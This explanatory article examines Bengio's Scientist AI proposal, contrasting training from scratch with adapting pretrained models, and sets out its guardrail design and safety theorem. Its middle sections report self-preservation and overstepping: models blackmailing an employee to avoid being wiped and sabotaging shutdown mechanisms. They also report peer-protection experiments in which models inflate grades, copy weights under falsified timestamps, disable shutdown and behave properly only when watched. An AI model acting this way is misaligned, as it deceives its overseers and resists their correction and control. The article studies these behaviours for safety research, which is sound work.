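# Training Scientist AI from Scratch or Adapting a Pretrained Language Model

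## What Scientist AI is and the two ways to train it

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit laboratory he founded for the purpose. Researchers could use the system to evaluate hypotheses, and companies could use it to check the actions a less trusted AI proposes and block the harmful ones.

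Engineers can train Scientist AI in two ways. They can start with a neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are random, and train it from the start on specially prepared data, which costs about as much as building a leading language model. Or they can train an existing language model further, which is far cheaper, but then the mathematical safety argument that Bengio's group has published no longer applies. Whether the proposal is practical depends largely on this choice.

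In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued for a non-agentic alternative to the autonomous agents that AI companies were building. The plan from the beginning was to use both routes, fine-tuning an existing model into a safety filter in the short term and training a new system from scratch in the long term. Bengio launched LawZero that June. In *Introducing LawZero*, he gave as his reason the evidence that leading models had begun to deceive, cheat and resist replacement, and he compared the system he wanted to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. About a year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalized the proposal with definitions, requirements and a safety theorem. The system is still being built, and in July 2026 LawZero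 (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

### How developers make an ordinary language model

The first and largest phase is pretraining. Developers run a huge body of text through a neural network and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model continues any text the way such text usually continues. If it receives the opening of a flat-Earth pamphlet, it produces more text arguing that the Earth is flat.

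Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a human rater or an automatic test scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Bengio objects to both phases because he fears that either can leave a model with implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may not be able to see. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning selects outputs for their effect on a rater or on the world.

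Scientist AI keeps much of this machinery. In a podcast interview recorded in April 2026 with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the raw text, the network architectures and the optimisation method could all stay the same. He would change how the text is presented to the network and what quantity training optimises. Training would not use reinforcement learning, so it would resemble pretraining more than any later stage.

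LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates how the outputs differ with the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030." A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so its number measures how likely that wording is. Scientist AI would return the probability that it rains that day, something like 0.05.

### Predictor, Explainer and guardrail

The network that returns this number is the Predictor. It takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and gives a probability, written *Q*(*y* | *x*). Training pushes that probability towards a target:

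*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *D*ₙ is the training set of *n* records, and *P*₀ is the prior, a broad initial weighting of possible causal accounts of the world that favours shorter ones. Conditioning on the records raises the weight of accounts that explain them well and lowers the weight of the rest. The result, *P*ₙ, is called the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest, in a narrow sense, if it approximates this posterior. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because of too little data, a bad prior or limited computing power, but it must not change an answer because of the effects the answer would have.

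To ensure this, the design requires consequence invariance, which means that training may never reward or select a Predictor for what its answers cause in the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the team's World Cup result. He can make his forecast come true by predicting a defeat and then throwing the match. A Predictor whose training signal comes only from a fixed set of past records gets no reward for making its forecasts come true in this way, although it can still answer questions about what its forecasts would cause.

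The second part is the Explainer. Given an observation or a query, it proposes unobserved statements (latent variables, in the jargon) that might help explain it, and the Predictor then assigns those statements probabilities. For a mathematical conjecture the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. If the Predictor finds each step likely, it can be more confident in the conjecture than it would have been at a glance. The Explainer does not have to be neutral. As Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, see it, a misleading proposal matters little so long as a neutral estimator judges it. (They call the two parts the generator and the estimator. The 2025 paper had a "world model" and an "inference machine" in roughly these roles.)

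Around both sits ordinary program code, the scaffold, which decides what to release. Before it releases an answer it puts two further questions to the Predictor: how likely is a specified harm *H* if the answer goes out, and how likely is *H* if it does not? The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale,

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

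and withholds the answer when Δ reaches a set threshold. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30%, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1% (LawZero gives no figure for this), Δ would be about 3.7. The same comparison works for an action that some other company's agent proposes, and this is the use Bengio wants to reach first.

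A system that blocks things is making choices, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold combined with an outside agent can be agentic even if the Predictor is not. They want any agency to be in code that people can read. Fornasiere and colleagues break agency into the range of actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence, each a matter of degree. Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of intelligence but a very narrow range of actions and very little preference among outcomes.

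### The flat-Earth claim in training

Both routes use the same recipe. Suppose, for example, that the raw text contains a web page claiming that the Earth is flat.

The first step is contextualization, which rewrites the text as one of two kinds of record. Most text becomes a communication act, with the source, venue and date attached, such as "This site stated in 2025: the Earth is flat". That record is true even though the claim it reports is false. The other kind uses factual syntax, a distinct wording that asserts something about the world directly. Among the observed records, Bengio and colleagues reserve it for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements. Their own example is looser than this rule, since it counts "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and someone will have to decide many such cases. The formal paper gives requirements for contextualization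 but no finished algorithm. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested in an interview that existing language models could do the labelling, Bengio said that this was the plan.

Next, the Explainer has to explain the record. The unobserved statements it considers must include the claim itself, "the Earth is flat", written in factual syntax. They can also include others, for instance that the writer belongs to a group whose members share the belief.

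The Predictor then gives each of these statements a probability, and training adjusts the weights according to how well the whole set explains the record and agrees with everything else in the data. Write *R* for the record and *X* for "the Earth is flat". Then

*Q*(*R*) = *Q*(*R* | *X*) *Q*(*X*) + *Q*(*R* | not *X*) *Q*(not *X*).

The Predictor can assign *R* a high probability without assigning one to *X*, because people write such pages even though the Earth is round. A high value for *Q*(*X*) would conflict with many measurements, so the best fit has *Q*(*X*) close to zero and a high probability on the statement about the group.

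This should help when a claim is repeated many times. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with flat-Earth pages. Each page makes an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim, while a Predictor trained on contextualized records mainly learns more about the people who make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the other evidence puts the odds at a billion to one against a flat Earth, and that a flat-Earth page is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. One page halves the odds against. Thirty pages, counted as independent evidence, bring the odds to about even, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. If one movement produced all thirty, they should count for little more than one. Marking text as speech is therefore not enough to protect the Predictor from repetition, because the Explainer also has to find the pages' common cause.

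Wiblin objected that current language models don't say that the Earth is flat. Bengio agreed about conspiracy theories but pointed to biases that most people share. These biases are a more useful test, and a harder one, because far fewer measurements contradict them than contradict a flat Earth.

After training, a user can ask how likely someone is to say something, or how likely it is to be true. "Would a member of the Flat Earth Society say that the Earth is flat?" should get a probability near one, while "The Earth is flat", written in factual syntax, should get a probability near zero. According to Bengio, a normal language model lets users ask only the first kind of question, whatever persona the prompt sets up.

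This assumes that factual syntax keeps its meaning in subjects where the training data contain almost no verified facts, such as politics or psychology. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training needs some verified statements, and that machine-checked proofs and program outputs supply plenty. These teach the network what an assertion about the world looks like, so that people can later use the same form to ask about anything else. If the network generalises poorly to other subjects, he expects uncertain answers, with probabilities far from both zero and one. A worse possibility, which the formal paper also recognises, is that "*X* is true" comes to mean "people say *X*", which would make the Predictor confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that requiring the explanation to include whether each claim is true helps to prevent this, and that a real fact explains more of the data than separate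 opinions do. They treat these as assumptions to test, for example with pairs of queries that differ only in syntax.

### The two routes and the options between them

The theorem in the formal paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and its argument starts from how rare such Predictors are among randomly initialised networks. In this paper, the Predictor must also see only contextualized data, whereas a pretrained language model has already been trained on an enormous quantity of raw text. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model.

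| Option | Starting weights | Training data | Does the theorem apply? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale training from scratch | Random | Contextualized throughout | Yes, if its other assumptions hold | Billions of dollars |
| Small model from scratch | Random | Contextualized throughout | Only if so small a model still meets the other assumptions | Within reach of an academic laboratory |
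| Adaptation after filtered pretraining | A language model pretrained on text without the most worrying material | Filtered raw text, then contextualized | No | A new pretraining run, plus adaptation |
| Adaptation of an existing model | An existing language model, preferably a base model | Raw text, then contextualized | No | Far below a full run |

In the April interview, Bengio said the guarantee holds only if the model is trained from scratch. He still thinks adapting a pretrained model is worth doing, and said it would probably be fine, depending on how much further training developers are willing to do. He wants the programme to produce weak assurances early and stronger ones later, so that some assurance is available whenever time runs out. The first step is an improvised guardrail that doesn't meet some of the theorem's conditions.

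Bengio also wants to run cheap experiments before anyone pays for a full training run, which LawZero could not fund alone. One set would train models of under about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare each with an openly available language model of the same size, trained on the same data. The other would continue training a larger pretrained model with the Scientist AI objective and measure deception along the way. He hopes to see deception fall steadily without a loss of ability. Changes in ability are hard to measure, though, because his team has found that most open models lose benchmark points after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that these models had overfitted to the benchmarks.

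Neither set of experiments tests a large model trained from scratch, which would cost billions. The small models will have the right starting point but may be too weak to deceive anyone in ways that matter. The adapted models will be capable, but they will start from weights trained on raw human text. If adaptation succeeds, that would support the training method but weaken the case for paying to train from scratch, the only route the theorem covers. If it fails, the result would be hard to interpret, because the cause could be the new objective or something the model learned during pretraining.

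## How pretrained models come to carry goals

A model could learn during pretraining to behave like someone who has goals. People write to persuade, sell, complain or keep a job, and a network predicts their words better if it can infer their goals. In September 2026, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a model that reproduces the patterns in such text also reproduces the writers' goals.

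### From predicting people to acting like them

Suppose the training text includes an email thread in which a manager tells an engineer that the company is closing her project, and the network has to predict her reply. Grammar and stock phrases are enough to predict the greeting. To predict that she will bring up the sales figures, it helps to represent that she wants the project to survive, that she has seen those figures, and that her manager worries about costs. Training keeps whatever improves prediction, so over billions of passages the network comes to contain something that works like a model of a writer's aims and beliefs, including the step from wanting an outcome to choosing words that might bring it about.

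The network also has to infer who is writing. One way to describe its output is as a weighted average over possible writers or characters *c*, where *t* is the text so far and *w* is what comes next:

*P*(*w* | *t*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *t*, *c*) *P*(*c* | *t*), summed over *c*.

A prompt changes the weights *P*(*c* | *t*). If the text begins by describing an AI that manages a company's email, such characters become more likely and the output follows what they would write. If an engineer has also connected the model to software that carries out certain outputs, such as a command to send a message, the system performs those actions when the model predicts that the character would.

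Post-training raises the weight of one character, the helpful assistant, in almost every context, but perhaps not by enough in unusual ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant has 95% of the weight and a scheming science-fiction computer has 5%, and that a prompt about an AI facing deletion is 20 times as likely in text about the schemer as in text about the assistant. Given that prompt, the odds in favour of the assistant fall from 19 to 1 to slightly worse than even. This is a simplified picture, since real networks may not store characters separately, but it explains how a model could behave well in ordinary chats and badly in a scene that resembles science fiction.

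### Where a downloaded model's agency can come from

A team that adapts an existing model starts from weights someone else trained, and that training may have made the model agentic in three ways. One is through imitation of human writing, and Bengio and colleagues think post-training amplifies this effect.

Pretrained models can also pick up goals by imitating AI systems. Chatbot output has spread across the web since late 2022, and developers now often add assistant dialogues, worked reasoning and records of agents using tools to the later part of pretraining. An agent trained by reinforcement learning behaves in ways that were rewarded during its training. A network that learns to predict the agent's records can learn the same behaviour without ever being rewarded itself.

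The last is reinforcement learning on the model itself, which Bengio divides into three kinds. Developers reward a model for reasoning its way to answers they can check, for completing tasks in the outside world, and for behaving in ways that human raters approve of. The rewards adjust the network only during training, but afterwards the model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task, so a model may come to pursue them as instrumental goals without anyone asking it to.

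Choosing a base model avoids only the reinforcement learning. Every base model has learned from human writing, and a recent one has probably also learned from the output of AI assistants and agents. A base model from before late 2022 would mostly avoid that output, but it would be far weaker than current models.

### Experiments on self-preservation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known experiments in 2025. In one of them, a model working through a fictional company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes responded by blackmailing him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of follow-up research reported in full in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In a separate test by Palisade Research,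 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, despite instructions not to interfere with it. The highest rate of sabotage was 97%, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026).

These figures show that finished models sometimes resist shutdown in artificial scenarios, but not which part of training was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it while training Claude to behave well, it might have been a side effect of training for ability, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools. They think that when the model had tools and faced deletion, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued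 it the way science fiction often does.

Three results support them. First, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in a sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the good behaviour belonged to the Claude character and not to the whole network. It still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude. Second, a base model trained on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before ordinary chat training misbehaved significantly less than a model that had only the chat training, although nobody had written the stories to resemble the test scenarios. Third, when Anthropic ran a small version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the rewards in that training had been teaching blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen.

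This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is not to blame. The experiments used reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. They barely test the much larger effort to train models to finish long, difficult tasks, which is what people who worry about agents mostly have in mind. The stories could also have worked without acting on the original cause. A more direct test would change the pretraining text and leave the later stages of training the same.

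Fine-tuning alone can also teach a model to argue for its own preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on example answers that object to shutdown by listing what would be lost, such as accumulated context and unfinished work. It then tested them in 36 new scenarios of up to eight exchanges each, and a judge scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the user kept asking for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that it stay available during a migration. The judge scored this 8, meaning that the model clearly advocated for itself but did not refuse or deceive. A model trained on other assistants' answers could therefore acquire this behaviour by accident.

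An argument about the cost of replacement may be correct. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark that Migliarini and colleagues designed to account for this. A model judges a proposed software upgrade twice, once as the system already in use and once as the candidate to replace it. If it invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second, the researchers count that as a bias towards its own survival.

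*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a March 2026 finding by Google DeepMind researchers that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. This looks like instrumental self-preservation, since the model resists shutdown when shutdown would interfere with something it has to do. But the finding doesn't settle where the behaviour comes from, because stressing the goal also makes the model more likely to play a single-minded character.

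### Models that protect other models

Bengio's main evidence for pretraining comes from a different behaviour, in which a model protects another AI from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models on tasks where doing the job properly would lead to another AI being shut down. The model either graded the other AI's work, knowing the company would retire that AI if it scored below a threshold, or managed the server that held the other AI's weights. Nobody told the model to protect the other AI. It was told only how their past work together had gone, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

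All eight models protected the peer in some way. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they expected someone to be watching. They did this more for trusted peers, but also for uncooperative ones. In one task, the model had to move only files updated in 2025 or later. The peer's weights dated from 2024, so Gemini 3 Pro copied the file and gave it a new timestamp. According to Kahn, that model copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs in some conditions, and Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more when it knew of a peer, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs, compared with 1% when it did not.

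Google DeepMind's explanation doesn't apply here, because the prompts contained none of the language it had identified about the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. Possible causes include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real preservation motive.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models but not its size. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different numbers when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for the version users can now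 test.

### Does peer protection point to pretraining?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio blamed pretraining for the goals that models carry. This surprised the interviewer, Wiblin, who expected the problem to start with companies' enormous efforts to make models proactive and goal-driven. Bengio replied that peer protection, in which one AI protects another, is hard to explain by rewards. It has no obvious benefit for the AI that does it, whereas people often protect others like themselves. He took this as a sign that pretraining is still a large part of the cause.

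The replicators tested part of this idea by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, they found no significant difference between the protection given to the human and to the AI. This result fits the broad version of Bengio's argument, since human writing is full of people who cover for a colleague, but it fits the narrower version less well, because the models showed no special loyalty to other AIs. It also fits an explanation from post-training. A model that has learned to avoid harming people, and applies the lesson too widely, would be reluctant to get anyone fired or deleted. Claude Haiku's open refusals read very much like this kind of reluctance.

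The study also compared stages of training in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3 percentage points after fine-tuning on example answers, 17.5 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 15.1 in the final model. Copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while misbehaviour only when unwatched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Later training apparently changed the form of the misbehaviour without adding to it, which is evidence against those later stages being the source, at least in this model.

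However, this result does not test Bengio's inference, because it cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of the first round of fine-tuning. The base version of OLMo-3-7B cannot use tools, so it could not perform any of the four behaviours, and the earliest version compared had already been fine-tuned on example answers. A model this small may also move the wrong file by mistake. In the Qwen3.5 family, the replicators found more apparent peer protection in smaller models, and one explanation they offer is that weak models sometimes take the action without any intention behind it.

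Bengio has since weakened his own argument, writing in his September post that collaboration follows rationally from reward-seeking whenever agents have overlapping goals. He was discussing incidents such as the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board and helped one another. According to *Liquid Intelligence*, the nearest thing to a consensus among safety researchers is a similar account, in which cooperation made sense for copies of the same models and could follow from how OpenAI trained them. Its author finds the evidence weak. If training can teach agents to cooperate for reward, they might go on helping peers when there is no reward to share. It is harder to explain this way why agents protect uncooperative peers, but a habit of cooperating can easily persist after the conditions that produced it are gone.

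Peer protection is therefore weak evidence about where such goals come from, because imitation, overextended safety training and learned cooperation could each explain it. The blackmail experiments are better evidence for Bengio's view, because the researchers changed what the base model had learned and saw its behaviour change.

### Whether a model that predicts agents is one

Even if the behaviour comes from pretraining, the network may not have goals. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a model which predicts agents need not be one, and Hubinger and colleagues explored what this would mean for safety in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). On this view the network is more like a physics engine, able to simulate both a character who schemes to survive and the engineer who wants to switch that character off, without sharing either one's goals. The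 Next Web (2026) offered a similar reading of the blackmail results, in which the test matched a familiar type of story and the model completed it. That explanation is less mysterious than one in which the model really has goals.

The name experiment fits this view, since a goal that belonged to the network should not depend so much on what the character is called. But a model run as an agent can do harm even if only the character has the goal. If the character sends the blackmail email, the employee is blackmailed whether or not the network itself has a goal of surviving. Post-training also pushes the network towards playing one character nearly all the time, and a simulator that keeps to one character is hard to tell apart from an agent.

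The distinction matters more for a team that wants to use the network as a Predictor. If the simulator view is right, a base model represents goals without pursuing them, and the team has to find a way to ask for facts without getting a character's opinion. If Bengio is right to fear implicit agency, some goals may persist whichever character is speaking. The peer-protection experiments can't show which view is right, because every model in them had been through post-training. Testing a base model on a text-only version of the same scenarios wouldn't settle it either, because a simulator would also write about characters who protect their friends. Researchers would need to look for a goal that stayed the same across many unrelated characters.

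A more sceptical objection came up in online discussion of the 2025 Scientist AI paper. The paper contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only learns from observations. One critic replied that he could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. If someone then played the highest-graded move, he argued, the classifier would have become a chess player, and the only change would be that people called its outputs moves. On this argument, whether a system is an agent may depend entirely on how people use its outputs.

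A defender of the paper answered that a powerful agent is worrying because training has selected its outputs to bring about an outcome, even when people try to prevent it, whereas an honest predictor's answers do not depend on what anyone will do with them. He proposed a scale of training signals, from a company's share price over several years to scores on answers alone, and said that agency should become less likely towards the second end. Another participant accepted the scale but said that, if agency is useful, a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra training might bring some agency back. Nobody in the discussion knew how large that effect would be.

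The chess example is right about the complete system, and Bengio agrees that a Predictor can drive an agent if someone asks it which action would achieve a goal. But it would be wrong to conclude that training makes no difference. A move-grader does nothing to win when nobody plays its moves. But a network with a hidden goal could skew its grades to get a particular move played, and careful use of its outputs would not necessarily reveal this.

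### How much agency a from-scratch run could avoid

Any version of Scientist AI would have to model people's goals, because it has to explain why they say what they say. Training from scratch on contextualized data could avoid the long period in which the network learns to continue people's text as if it were the writer. The engineer's email would appear from the start as a record of what she wrote, and an agent's log as a record of what the agent did.

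If imitation is the main source of agency, as the blackmail research suggests, training from scratch has a real advantage over using any existing base model, provided that contextualization works as intended. The advantage would be much smaller if the main source is agent training, as Wiblin suspected. A team could then avoid most of the problem at a fraction of the price by choosing a base model, especially one whose pretraining data contained few agent records. Bengio thinks both phases contribute, which would put the benefit somewhere in between, but no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

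On the simulator view, a base model has little agency of its own, so starting from random weights would do almost nothing to reduce it. The risk in adapting a pretrained model would be that its factual answers come from another simulated character, a narrator who sounds reliable. On the view that agency lies wholly in how people use a system's outputs, the starting weights are irrelevant, and the scaffold needs the same scrutiny whether the model is adapted or trained from scratch.

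## Why the safety theorem assumes random starting weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a Predictor that started this way has harmful goals, they must have come from its own training or from an unlucky draw of starting weights. The safety theorem is an attempt to show that both are very unlikely. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested that not much evil could come from a randomly initialised network, and said the protection covers anything such a network could not do without incredible luck.

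A trained Predictor is very different from a random network, so Bengio and colleagues also have to show that training preserves the random network's harmlessness. They argue that serious harm requires many wrong answers that fit together, that Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare at every level of training loss, and that nothing in the training favours those Predictors.

### What makes a Predictor dangerous

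The designers choose a harmful event, *H*, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. Bengio and colleagues compare two policies. Under one, the system releases every answer that its guardrail allows. Under the other, it never releases anything. The difference in the log-odds of *H* is the Predictor's residual risk:

*a*(*Q*) = logit *P*ₙ(*H* | guarded release using *Q*) − logit *P*ₙ(*H* | no release)

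They count a negative difference as zero, and they call a Predictor dangerous if *a*(*Q*) exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers set. For example, if the chance of *H* with no release is 1% and the limit is 0.1, a Predictor is dangerous when it raises that chance above about 1.1%.

This definition measures risk by the honest posterior, *P*ₙ, so a Predictor counts as dangerous only if an ideal reasoner with the same training data would expect harm from it. The theorem does not cover harm that nobody could have foreseen from those data. It also assumes that the ideal Predictor would stay within the limit, which checking each answer separately does not guarantee. If the effects added up, releasing a thousand answers that each raised the log-odds of *H* by 0.01 would raise them by 10 in all.

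The argument is about harms that require many wrong answers or a few very large errors. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and *H* is severe harm to a group of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to harm each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve every step. With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users and a 1 in 100 chance of error at each turn, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if the errors were independent. The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale.

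Coordinated errors are rare, but that gives little protection with the toxin question in LawZero's guardrail example, where one wrong answer might be enough to help a poisoner.

### The bound and its two factors

Random starting weights produce a range of possible Predictors, called the initialization distribution. These Predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior's. **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band.

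Training moves Predictors into lower bands, and it may also favour some Predictors over others with the same loss. **C_bad** limits this second effect. At every training step and in every band, the dangerous fraction among trained Predictors must be at most C_bad times the dangerous fraction among random networks with the same loss. Theorem 5.26 in the paper then states that, at any step *t*,

Pr(the Predictor at step *t* is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

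The chance in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of the chances in the separate bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

Random networks are harmless mainly because they are incompetent, and training makes them competent. The theorem therefore uses bands to compare only networks with equal loss, so that an incompetent network's harmlessness doesn't count as evidence about a competent one. The theorem also applies to every step of training, whereas developers could learn little about their actual Predictors from a result about perfectly trained ones.

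A toy case with invented numbers shows how the two factors work. Suppose the harm needs 40 wrong answers, and that a random network in any band makes each of them with probability 1 in 10, independently of the others. Then R_shell is 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose training happens to make such networks a trillion times as common as they were. The bound is still

10¹² × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10⁻²⁸.

Now suppose the developers start from pretrained models, and in the worst band 1 in 100 of the possible starting points contains a character that makes all 40 errors together, perhaps because it is protecting another AI. One cause now produces every error, so the 40 probabilities can no longer be multiplied together, and R_shell is 0.01. C_bad must be at least 1, because the inequality must also hold before training starts. The best possible bound is therefore 1%. If training makes the character a hundred times as common, the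 bound rises to 100% and gives no assurance. Even a 1% bound would not satisfy Bengio, who told 80,000 Hours that he finds a 1% chance of something going really badly unacceptable.

### Why training should not favour dangerous Predictors

C_bad would be large if training rewarded Predictors for steering the world. Bengio sees this flaw in earlier proposals for oracle AIs, which would only answer questions. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could lie now so that people give it more computing power later. It could also make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by getting everyone killed.

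Consequence invariance is meant to rule this out, and it also covers developers' manual decisions. If developers released two versions and kept the one whose users had fewer accidents, they would be selecting a Predictor for its effects. They may include what happened after release in the data for a later run, but only as ordinary records. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk to AI safety researchers, extended the rule to anticipated effects. Otherwise, a network could use its world model to find biased predictions that would reduce its later errors.

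Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, as a symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A training process that favoured one future over another equally probable one would fail this condition, because swapping the two futures would reverse which one it favoured.

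A random walk illustrates the idea. A marker moves one step left or right along the whole numbers, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. If the Predictor gives a 70% chance of a step to the right, then 70% becomes the true chance. Every forecast between 25% and 75% fulfils itself in this way. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast to give, so a Predictor could steer the marker while still forecasting accurately.

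Exchanging left and right changes nothing about the past or the prior in this example. A consequence-invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

*Q*(right | position *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | position −*z*).

To steer the marker towards +5, a Predictor would have to favour a step to the right at both +3 and −3. The equation rules this out, because a forecast of 70% at +3 requires a forecast of 30% at −3.

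Steering towards zero satisfies the equation because mirroring leaves it unchanged, a gap the paper acknowledges. In a second version of the example, the marker starts at a random point on a ring and moves around it. No position on the ring is special, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer towards any particular one. For real-world events, the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's queries can express them, which the paper does not analyse.

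Training has to satisfy consequence invariance, but individual Predictors may still violate it. A partly trained network makes uneven errors, and some of them could happen to push events in one direction. Consequence invariance is therefore a reason to expect a modest C_bad, but it does not determine the value. Training also rewards properties such as coherence and fit to the data, which dangerous Predictors might happen to have more of. Bengio and colleagues call the formal condition strong and hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the practical rule for future work.

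### How a pretrained start breaks the argument

Requirement 3.25 in the paper allows training only on contextualized data, so a model first trained on raw text cannot meet it, no matter how it is trained later.

Remark 3.27 excludes a pretrained start because the Predictor needs enough contextualized data to learn what factual statements mean.

The remark does not mention the initialization distribution, but the rest of the argument supports a well-founded inference that a pretrained start would also raise R_shell. The paper argues that R_shell is small when the starting networks come from an unstructured distribution. Bengio gave the same reason in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that the guarantees arise because training starts from an incapable network and then pushes it away from bad behaviour. Pretrained weights are highly structured and very capable.

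Read strictly, the theorem cannot apply to a single downloaded model, because it assumes that training never arrives at a Predictor that had no chance of being the starting point. With only one possible starting point, the first update breaks this assumption. Developers could fix this by adding a little random noise to the downloaded weights, which would create many possible starting points. The proof could then work, because the algebra doesn't require the initial network to be untrained. But R_shell would now be the largest dangerous fraction, in any band, among networks drawn from around a model trained on many stories about deceptive machines. The argument that this fraction is tiny would no longer apply, so developers would lose their reason to believe that the bound is small.

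A more detailed version of the bound, in an appendix, has a separate term for this effect. The term measures how much more weight the starting distribution puts on dangerous Predictors than a neutral distribution would. In the toy case, the increase from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1 in 100 is a factor of 10³⁸, far more than the trillionfold effect of training that the original bound could allow for.

A model that has been through reinforcement learning also breaks Requirement 3.36, which forbids any training signal that depends on consequences. Treating the start of the adaptation phase as step zero would only move the problem to another part of the bound, even if that phase includes no reinforcement learning, because the starting distribution would then include whatever the model learned from the earlier rewards.

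Choosing a base model avoids most of this problem. But developers who add records of agents' actions to the pretraining data may keep only the successful ones. This selects the data by the consequences of those actions, even though the developers never reward the network for its own actions.

### Whether the premises hold for a run from scratch

Random starting weights make the theorem's premises more plausible, but nobody has measured either factor. R_shell covers every band that random weights could in principle reach, including those with very low loss. A randomly drawn network is extremely unlikely to predict as well as a trained model, so researchers cannot estimate the dangerous fraction in those low-loss bands by simple sampling. Bengio and colleagues propose two tests but do not run them. The first is to search for dangerous Predictors among trained networks with similar loss. Finding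 many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The second is to check whether gradients and other quantities available to the training process can predict a stand-in for danger. If they can, C_bad may be large.

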